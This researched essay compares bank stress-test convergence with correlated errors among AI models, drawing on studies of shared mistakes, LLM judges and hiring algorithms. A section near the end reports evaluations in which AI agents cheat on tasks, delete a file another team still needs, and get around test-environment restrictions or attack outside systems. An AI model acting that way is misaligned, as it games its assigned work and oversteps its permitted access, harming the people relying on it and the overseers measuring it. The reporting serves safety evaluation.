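For example, a federal regulator's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage finance companies, failed to detect that they were insolvent. The test used a milder fall in house prices than the one that occurred, and its model predicted too few defaults.

### Rhee and Dogra's model of a test that misjudges sound banks

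Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's model instead of developing their own. *Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) shows how an imperfect test could lead to this even if the regulator seeks only the public good, investors are rational and no bank wants to copy another. An earlier draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), sets out the paper's model in detail.

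In the draft's model, the economy ends up in state G with probability *p* and otherwise in state D. Each bank first chooses between two sound projects, a "good" one that pays only in state G and a "diversifying" one that pays only in state D. Society is better off with some of each, because people would suffer badly in a state where they had nothing. With the preferences assumed in the draft, the best share of "good" projects is exactly *p*.

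Some bad banks then join the market with projects that never pay. Every bank needs to borrow an amount *x* to continue, but investors cannot tell the three types apart. The regulator's test identifies the good banks but cannot distinguish diversifying banks from bad ones, since both do poorly in the one crisis the regulator understands. If the regulator publishes the results, investors lend to the good banks at low rates and are suspicious of the rest.

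In an illustrative case, *p* is 0.7, *x* is 0.5, and there are 70 good banks, 30 diversifying banks and 40 bad ones. Without published results, all the banks can borrow, and good and diversifying banks each earn an expected profit of 0.3. Publishing the results raises a good bank's profit to 0.5, lowers a diversifying bank's to zero, and leaves some diversifying banks without a loan.

Once the banks have chosen their projects, publishing still does no harm to society as a whole and often helps, because less money goes to bad banks. A regulator who decides at that stage will therefore always be willing to publish.

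But if banks know that the regulator will publish, more of them choose the good project from the start. As diversifying projects become scarcer, they become more valuable in state D, and the shift stops when the extra value makes up for the suspicion they attract. With these numbers, that happens at 87.5 good banks for every 12.5 diversifying ones. If state D then occurs, the economy produces 12.5 units instead of 30. By the draft's measure, this loss of variety lowers welfare by far more than publication raised it when the banks' choices were fixed.

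The best policy is therefore one the regulator commits to before banks choose. Rhee and Dogra find that the regulator should publish when bad banks are very common or very rare, and stay silent in between. When bad banks are very common, lending has largely stopped, and publishing at least restores it for the good banks. When they are very rare, a bank that does not pass is almost certainly a diversifying one, so publishing helps it. This promise is hard to keep because silence always looks wasteful once the banks have chosen.

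In an extension in the draft, the regulator chooses how strict the test is. A test that lets some bad banks pass can be better than one that catches them all, because a sound but unusual bank that fails it faces less stigma.

All of this assumes that the test cannot recognise any diversifying banks. If a regulator learned to recognise them, publication would no longer discourage variety. The model also leaves out regulators helping bad banks improve, which is a large part of what real supervisors try to do.

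### Does secrecy prevent convergence?

In Rhee and Dogra's model, the regulator decides whether to publish *results*. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study whether banks should know how the regulator calculates them, and find drawbacks either way. Banks can game a model they know, but if the model is secret, they may avoid useful investments for fear of failing. An easier test can fix the second problem, but some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk.

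The Fed long preferred to keep the details of its stress-test models secret, partly to preserve variety among banks. In 2017 it warned that releasing all the details might lead banks to alter their businesses to suit the models and make their holdings more correlated. It also required banks to run their own tests. In 2011 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, compared a regulator who did all the work to a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem, according to the Risk.net commentary *DFAST monoculture is its own test*.

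However, Bräuning and Fillat found that banks converged even in years when the Fed's model was still secret. Banks saw their results every year and could work out roughly which loans had hurt those results. A 2017 paper from the Office of Financial Research, cited in the Risk.net commentary, found that loan losses in the milder of the Fed's two scenarios predicted losses in the harsher one almost perfectly. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the tests had become too predictable after the Fed disclosed more about them.

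Since then the Fed has made its stress tests more open. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its models. Objections to the plan included the risk of a "model monoculture" and of weaker risk management inside banks, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the changes by six votes to one. The Fed will seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Many banks also no longer have to run their own tests. If openness makes banks more alike, tested banks should now converge faster than they did under secrecy.

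### In Europe, similarity fell

European evidence suggests the opposite. In *Gaming the Test?*, a study for the European Central Bank, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) compared banks in the EU-wide tests, 79 in 2021 and 95 in 2023, with untested banks of a similar type. The tested banks' portfolios became about 1 percent less similar in the months before a test and about 2 percent less similar during and after it.

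To prepare for the tests, the banks that went on to score in the bottom quarter raised their main capital ratio by two percentage points, largely by reducing risky assets. But they did so in different ways, and the weakest banks became less like other banks, whereas in America the weakest had moved towards the strongest. The result held for several ways of dividing up the portfolios. It was less consistent for loans alone, where similarity fell clearly in 2021 but showed some temporary increases in 2023.

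Differences in the tests may explain this. European banks use their own models to project losses, and supervisors then check the work. Two banks with the same loans can therefore get different results and have different reasons to change. European tests also have no formal pass mark, whereas an American bank that fell short could lose the right to pay dividends. Barbieri and colleagues suggest that using banks' own models may counteract the pressure to converge.

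American evidence casts some doubt on that explanation. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets but below the threshold for the Fed's own tests had to test themselves, using scenarios from their regulators. Gandhi and Purnanandam found that these banks' share prices also moved more closely together after 2013, which would not be expected if running their own tests were enough to keep banks different from one another.

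The timing of the studies may matter more. The American research compares banks before and after annual testing began. The European study compares the months around two tests, years after the European Central Bank's first major examination of its largest banks in 2014. If European banks converged in the early years, a study that starts around 2020 would miss it. They could also have moved slightly apart around each test while remaining more alike than before testing began.

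The European comparison group is also imperfect. Even after matching, the tested banks were on average about 18 times as large as the untested ones, so anything that affected only very large banks in those years could look like an effect of the test. American researchers face a milder version of this problem, because their untested banks are also smaller than the tested ones. The dispute would be easier to settle if someone applied the same measure of similarity to banks on both continents, using data that start before either had a regular test.

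### The case that the tests made banks safer

Stress tests were never meant to make banks different from one another. The first American round, in early 2009, was meant to find out which banks could survive a crisis already under way. Judge credits it with providing credible information about the banks and helping the financial system recover. It worked partly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. Some of that money could rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere, so regulators could be honest about weak banks.

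Later stress tests raised banks' capital, an increase that Bräuning and Fillat, who also document the convergence, call extraordinary. Banks' capital shortfalls in the tests shrank even though the scenarios did not get easier. In the 2018 scenario, for example, unemployment rose from 4.1 to 10 percent. In June 2026 the Fed again found that the largest banks could withstand a severe recession, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. Because that finding comes from the test, it cannot rule out a weakness that the test misses.

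Capital helps in any crisis, including one that nobody imagined. In the earlier example, the first bank could have passed by raising $1.8 billion in capital instead of changing its loans. It would then have been safer in both crises without becoming more like its neighbour.

Whether safer but more similar banks are an improvement depends on the size of each effect. Suppose two banks each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, so the chance that both fail that year is 0.25 percent. If testing cuts each bank's chance to 1 percent but makes them fail only together, the chance of a double failure rises to 1 percent. If testing cuts each bank's chance to 0.2 percent, double failures become rarer than before, however alike the banks are. The American studies found a modest rise in similarity, far short of banks that always fail together, but they do not estimate how much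 less likely each bank became to fail.

### Shared tests for AI models

Microsoft published Judge's paper as part of an effort to learn from other industries how to test AI. By analogy with banks, a dangerous-capability test would correspond to the crisis scenario, the people or software that grade it to the Fed's model, and a delayed or forbidden release to the ban on dividends. Developers would change their training data and methods in response, as banks changed their loans.

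If the analogy holds, the number of developers matters less than how much depends on one test. A developer whose model fails would have good reason to copy the methods of those that passed. Rhee and Dogra's argument also applies to AI. If a developer makes a model safe in an unusual way that a standard test cannot detect, buyers who see only that the model failed will treat it like a careless developer's, and the next company will choose the familiar method. Rhee and Dogra's remedy, a more forgiving test, applies less well because a dangerous AI model that passes could kill people, which is worse than the money wasted when a bad bank passes.

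Banks and AI developers also differ in ways that make convergence harder to predict. Any bank can sell the loans that lose most in a test scenario. Developers may reach the same test score by different methods, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and their models would then have different weaknesses despite the identical scores. AI also has no obvious equivalent of capital, a single reserve that absorbs losses of every kind. The closest may be general precautions, such as monitoring a model in use and being able to withdraw it quickly, which help even when the test has missed a flaw.

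Present AI laws resemble the European bank tests more than the American ones. California, New York and Illinois have large developers write their own safety plans, and no AI law in force makes release depend on passing one common test, though that could change. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that bank stress tests spread around the world, including to China, without explicit coordination between central banks. It also says that private standards persist partly because they save policymakers work. An AI evaluation that became popular for the same reason could shape models in many countries at once.

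The bank studies suggest a prediction about AI developers but did not measure them. Researchers also lack a before-and-after comparison for AI like the one Dodd-Frank made possible for banks. To make one, they would have to record how often different developers' models fail on the same cases before and after a rule takes effect, using cases that are not in the shared test. They would also need to compare developers subject to the rule with some who are not, and these may be hard to find because there are so few developers at the frontier.

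## How similar are the errors of different developers' AI models?

Researchers have compared the mistakes of several hundred language models, but nobody has done so before and after an AI law. Most of the studies use multiple-choice tests, which make it easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and every question has one right answer and three wrong ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 of the questions, or 40. If each picks its wrong answers at random, they will choose the same one a third of the time, on about 13 questions. Now suppose that testers find this instead:

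| Out of 1,000 questions | Expected by chance | Found by the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 48 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 72 |

Both models are wrong on 120 questions, three times as many as expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with an expected 33 percent. Excess agreement is the difference between the observed and expected figures. Identical wrong answers are more troublesome than different ones because someone who checks one model against the other will take the match as confirmation.

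Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the average rate was 60 percent, against 33 percent by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

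On Hugging Face, two models agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and another 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture (the basic design of the network). On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The study's estimates imply that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong, while two models one standard deviation above the average would do so for about 74 percent. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises agreement only from about 40 to 45 percent, a smaller effect than that of sharing both a developer and an architecture.

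Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. That is closer than the 97 percent match between two Meta models, one of which was apparently built on the other. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the Google and Writer models, so their match is hard to explain.

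### A similarity score, and models as judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine right and wrong answers in one score, which they call CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models give the same answer, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would. In the example above, the models give the same answer on 792 questions, and unrelated models would do so on about 653, so the score is (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.40. Unrelated models score 0. The full version of the score uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice. If one model puts 51 percent on the first of two options and another puts 51 percent on the second, they give different answers but count as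 nearly alike.

Goel and colleagues studied more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*. Among the more than 100 open-weight models, they found that the more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly capable models from other developers.

Similarity also affects testing, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen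 model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had done better, with 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

Kim and colleagues found the same bias and attributed it to judges marking as correct the mistakes they would have made themselves. Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem if the two companies' models make the same mistakes. Using a different type of judge doesn't fully solve it either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI grader, and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong in the same places.

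### Hard questions and tempting answers

All these results depend on the baseline. In the example, the testers assumed that a model is equally likely to miss any question, but some questions are harder than others. Suppose a third of the 1,000 questions are hard, and each model misses 60 percent of those and none of the rest. Each model still gets 80 percent right overall. Even if their mistakes on the hard questions are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 333 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 120 questions. The testers found the same number, so differences in difficulty alone would explain the excess.

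Tempting wrong answers can explain the other half of the finding. If one wrong option accounts for three-quarters of all mistaken answers and the rest are split equally between the other two, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg had worked on the Kim study, and Manish Raghavan had co-written the 2021 paper that began the research on algorithmic monoculture. They used a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

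$$P_{ij} = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* measures how easy the item is, *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The method treats each answer option as an item, so it accounts for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions.

With this baseline, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank but did not disappear.

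The models on Helm could be alike even if question difficulty seems to explain their agreement, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to agree no more than difficulty would explain, although they probably have much of their training and design in common. Any question that all of OpenAI's models missed was counted as hard. Once the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. If all the models on Helm are alike, the method could be missing their similarity in the same way. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

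Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data cannot settle whether there is a monoculture. The evidence is clearer for the Hugging Face models, which are more varied. These models fall into two clusters that correspond roughly to who made them and how, rather than to skill in different subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign of some real monoculture.

Flawed tests make models' errors look more similar. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models it tested had got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from that level to 100 percent. All 37 models gave the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

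Such flaws matter more as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 questions out of 1,000, and good models all give the true answer to those. These 20 answers would be 5 percent of the marked errors for a model with 400, but 40 percent for a model with 50. Better models would then seem to make more similar mistakes partly because a larger share of their marked errors are correct answers. Neither Kim and colleagues' baseline nor Goel and colleagues' allows for this, so it could explain some of the trend they both found.

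The argument about regulation depends as much on why the errors are similar as on how similar they are. If some questions are hard for any language model, a new developer's model will miss them too, so keeping small developers in business will not help. If the similarity comes from shared data or methods, a developer who works differently could reduce it.

### Predictions, forecasts and job applications

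On tasks other than exams, the evidence is mixed. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks to compare two accounts. In one, all models decide alike, so a person rejected by one model is rejected by all of them. In the other, equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's result depends on which model judges the case. The results fell between the two. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and even rewording the prompt made a single model's predictions vary.

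In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, each of 20 employers picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the employers had ranked people at random. But random ranking is a poor standard of comparison, because some applicants suit a job less well than others, and 20 competent human recruiters would also agree about many of them.

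A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

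That figure may be high largely because of how Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Suppose half of all events happen and two forecasters always answer about 50 percent, each varying independently at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and is comparable only if those researchers calculated errors in the same way. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

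Another way to express similarity is to ask how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran ten copies of one model as traders in a prediction market. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy working alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine frontier models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. The nine models were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but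 models from different families seem to provide more independent votes than copies of one model, though far fewer than the number of models.

Evidence from systems in use is scarce. The largest study is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), presented at the FAccT conference on fairness in computing. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a separate model for each kind of job compared their play with that of current employees. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent failed the screening for all ten.

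More people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce. In the researchers' simulation, people had to send 25 applications each before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1 percent. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, and the rejections fitted the pattern of independent decisions almost exactly. However, those applicants were fictitious and probably differed from one another less than real people do, which would make rejections look more independent.

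Bommasani and colleagues studied 1,746 positions for which employers used pymetrics models. Some employers used the same model as others, and every model relied on the same 12 games, so having many models does not guarantee variety. The models differed enough, though, that every applicant in the simulation passed at least one. They all came from one vendor and were not language models, so the study does not show how similar rival developers' systems are.

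### Why the models are alike

Shared training data is the best-supported cause of similar errors. Large language models all learn from much the same public web pages, including the same errors and points of view. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, by elmerdata, describes a 2022 experiment, also led by Rishi Bommasani, in which training on the same data reliably made systems' outcomes more alike. Building on the same foundation model did so only sometimes, depending on how the developers adapted it.

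Spiro offers some evidence that models learn their biases from people. Across five subject areas, the models' pattern of bias closely resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. But with only five subjects, the resemblance could be due to chance, and it disappeared in the smaller set of questions settled after the release.

Developers also train models on other models' outputs, because answers and labels written by people are slow and expensive to collect. A model that learns to reproduce another's answers will learn some of its mistakes. How much this adds to the similarity between different companies' models is unknown, partly because companies seldom say whose outputs they used. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker one's labels when the two made different mistakes before this training. If models continue to become more similar, training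 them on each other's outputs will improve them less.

Training methods are another likely cause. Most developers use the same basic network design, the transformer, and then train the model to give answers that people or other models rate highly. The title of the prediction-market study names this second stage, called preference optimisation, as the cause. Earlier research, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the code a model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from, and varied even less after training on human ratings.

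Something similar may explain why models resemble each other even where there are no right answers. A blog post by ClawSouls describes an experiment from the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. People also compare time to a river, so a fair test needs to compare the models' answers with people's. Another study that Kim and colleagues cite did this, and found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's were.

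Shared benchmarks probably also make models' errors more similar. Developers compete for high scores on the same public tests and adjust their training until their models do well. This cause has the least direct evidence, but it matters most for regulation because a compulsory test would have the same effect, as the stress tests apparently did on American banks.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists several explanations for the errors it found, including shared training, a tendency to read instructions too literally, and disagreement among the human graders who set the standard. Its data were not enough to separate these explanations, and no other study has done so.

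### Where the models differ

On safety tests, models from different developers can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for frontier models. One test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results, several of them as reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

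| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the true rate could be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large for such margins to explain. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

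The ranking of developers' models changes with the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to instructions that attackers hid in material an agent had to read. A customer who used both an OpenAI model and a Google model might therefore get some protection that two models from one company would not give.

Two models can cheat at different rates and still fail in the same situations. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats, so it and Gemini 3.8 Flash could both cheat in at most 0.8 percent of matched runs. But Flash might also cheat in every scenario where Astra does. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two models scenario by scenario, as Kim and colleagues did with exam questions.

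All the frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but in different ways, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet or attacked systems outside the test, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their test environment. The institute concludes that this behaviour depends largely on the details of training, not only on a model's ability.

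Google's results in the table support that conclusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so two models from one company can differ more than models from rival companies do. The exam studies mostly measure what models have learned from shared data. Cheating depends more on choices that each developer makes later in training, and those choices can still vary widely.

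### Would more developers mean more variety?

Models were already similar before most regulation applied. Goel and colleagues published their study in February 2025, and Kim and colleagues published theirs in June, before the EU's duties for model providers or the state laws applied. Safety rules therefore cannot have caused the similarity those studies found, though they could still add to it.

Even among the hundreds of models from many contributors on the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair agreed more than chance predicts. A rough calculation from Kim and colleagues' estimates shows how much changing the developer reduces this agreement. On Hugging Face, two models with the same developer and architecture agree about 41 points more than chance predicts. If both the developer and architecture differ, the excess falls by roughly a third, to about 27 points. On Helm, changing the developer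 removes only about 2 of 29 points. Some of the remaining agreement reflects hard questions rather than real similarity between models, but changing the developer would not remove that part either.

The formula for independent opinions leads to a similar result. If Kohli's correlation of about 0.44 held for all developers, the number of independent opinions would change as follows:

| Number of developers | Correlation of 0.44 | Correlation of 0.10 |
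|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

At the higher correlation, shrinking the market from five developers to three removes only 0.2 of an independent opinion, and adding developers could never bring the total above 2.3. Halving the correlation among five developers would raise the total from 1.8 to 2.7, a larger gain than doubling the number of developers would bring. At a correlation of 0.10, however, losing two of five developers removes a whole independent opinion. The third step in the critics' argument, that fewer developers means more similar systems, is therefore weak for mistakes that come from shared data. It could be much stronger for behaviour such as cheating, but nobody has published the correlation for that.

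New developers would have to build their models differently to add much variety in errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that ordinary training often fails to produce such differences unless someone aims for them. A startup that downloads Llama and trains it further on public data will probably repeat most of Llama's mistakes, but one that collects its own data or invents its own training method may not.

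The variety of errors therefore depends more on which developers leave the market than on how many do. Compliance costs are most likely to drive out small companies that adapt other developers' models, and losing them would remove little variety. Losing OpenAI or Anthropic could remove much more, because the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from them. But both companies can easily afford to comply.

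## When are shared flaws worse than many separate ones?

Shared flaws are worse than separate ones when a model without the flaw could have limited the damage. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patients' notes, and the model begins to leave out allergies. The hospital can switch to a second developer's model, or use it to check the summaries, unless that model has the same fault. But if one developer's model gives a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon, other models can't undo the harm by refusing the same request.

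The hospital faces *total-failure harm*, which occurs only when every system fails, because a working one could replace or check the others. The weapon involves *single-failure harm*, which requires only one developer's failure. When developers are similar, total-failure harm is more likely but single-failure harm is less likely.

### Four developers with the same risk

Suppose four developers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If *p* is that chance, *n* is the number of developers and their failures are independent, then

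$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - (1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = p^n$$

If their failures are perfectly correlated, either all four fail or none does, and both probabilities equal *p*.

| Four developers, 5% each | At least one fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Perfectly correlated failures | 5% | 5% |

The average number of failures is 0.2 a year in both rows, so correlation changes the average damage only if four failures at once do more or less damage than four separate ones.

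Suppose the first failure in a year does damage *A*, and the failure of all four does further damage *B*. The expected damage is about 0.185*A* if failures are independent (the *B* term is negligible) and 0.05*A* + 0.05*B* if they are perfectly correlated. So correlation is worse if *B* is more than about 2.7 times *A*. For a payment system with three working backups, *B* could be hundreds of times *A*, since customers would barely notice the first failure. For the weapon instructions, *B* is close to zero, because the terrorist needs only one source.

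### Adding a common cause

Real developers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a common cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, strikes every developer at once with probability *c*, which is 1 percent. To keep each developer's total risk at 5 percent, its chance *q* of failing for reasons of its own must satisfy

$$(1-c)(1-q) = 0.95$$

which makes *q* about 4.04 percent. The two probabilities become

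$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - (1-c)(1-q)^n, \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

| Number of developers | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 29% | 1.0% |

Adding developers barely reduces the chance of total failure, because it shrinks only the part that contains *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. That part is already only 0.16 percent with two developers and about 0.0003 percent with four. No number of developers can bring the total below 1 percent, but halving the chance of the common cause would cut it to about 0.5 percent with four developers.

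Having fewer developers can even reduce the expected damage. Going from four developers to two raises the chance of total failure by 0.16 percentage points and lowers the chance that at least one fails by 7.2 points. On these figures, losing two developers increases the expected damage only if total failure adds more than about 45 times the damage of the first failure. A payment network might meet that condition, but most uses of AI probably would not.

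These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how likely a frontier developer is to fail seriously, or how likely all of them are to fail from a common cause. The calculations also hold each developer's own risk constant, although competition or closer supervision could change it.

The critics' case would be stronger if a common cause of failure also became more likely as developers left the market. If its chance rose from 1 to 2 percent as the field shrank from four developers to two, the chance of total failure would rise from 1.0 to 2.1 percent. The measured similarity of models' errors is little reason to expect such a rise, because much of that similarity seems to come from data and methods that many developers already share. A compulsory test could more plausibly raise *c*, even if all four developers stayed in business.

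### Two firms that share a better algorithm

Sharing a system can also do harm when nothing breaks down. In the 2021 model of Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

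For example, take three candidates who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Suppose an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. One standard description of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, a firm can expect to hire someone of this value:

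| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and expect 1.236 each, although each would expect 1.241 if neither used it. The firm that hires second bears the loss. With the shared algorithm, it has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion.

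Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result by raising the algorithm's accuracy, starting from that of an evaluator, until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm has no preference between the two methods. At that point

$$F_A + S_{AA} = F_H + S_{AH}$$

Here *F* is the expected value of the person hired by the firm that goes first, and *S* is the same for the firm that goes second. *A* stands for the algorithm and *H* for a human evaluator, and the first letter after *S* gives the first firm's method. The proof assumes that a firm going second is better off behind a less accurate rival, who is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. That means *S<sub>AH</sub>* is smaller than *S<sub>HH</sub>*, so

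$$F_A + S_{AA} < F_H + S_{HH}$$

The left side is the firms' total payoff if both use the algorithm, and the right side is their total payoff if neither does. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but together they are still worse off. The proof also assumes that a firm going second gains from an independent ranking when its rival's is no more accurate than its own.

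The loss is usually small and occurs only under certain conditions. In the example above, it is about 0.5 percent and occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it will keep its own evaluator, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example in which the loss is about 4 percent, and another with three firms in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing does no harm or even helps.

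Later work has calculated limits on the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that when firms choose freely among shared and independent ranking methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach by themselves, and the gap is usually much smaller. If everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks.

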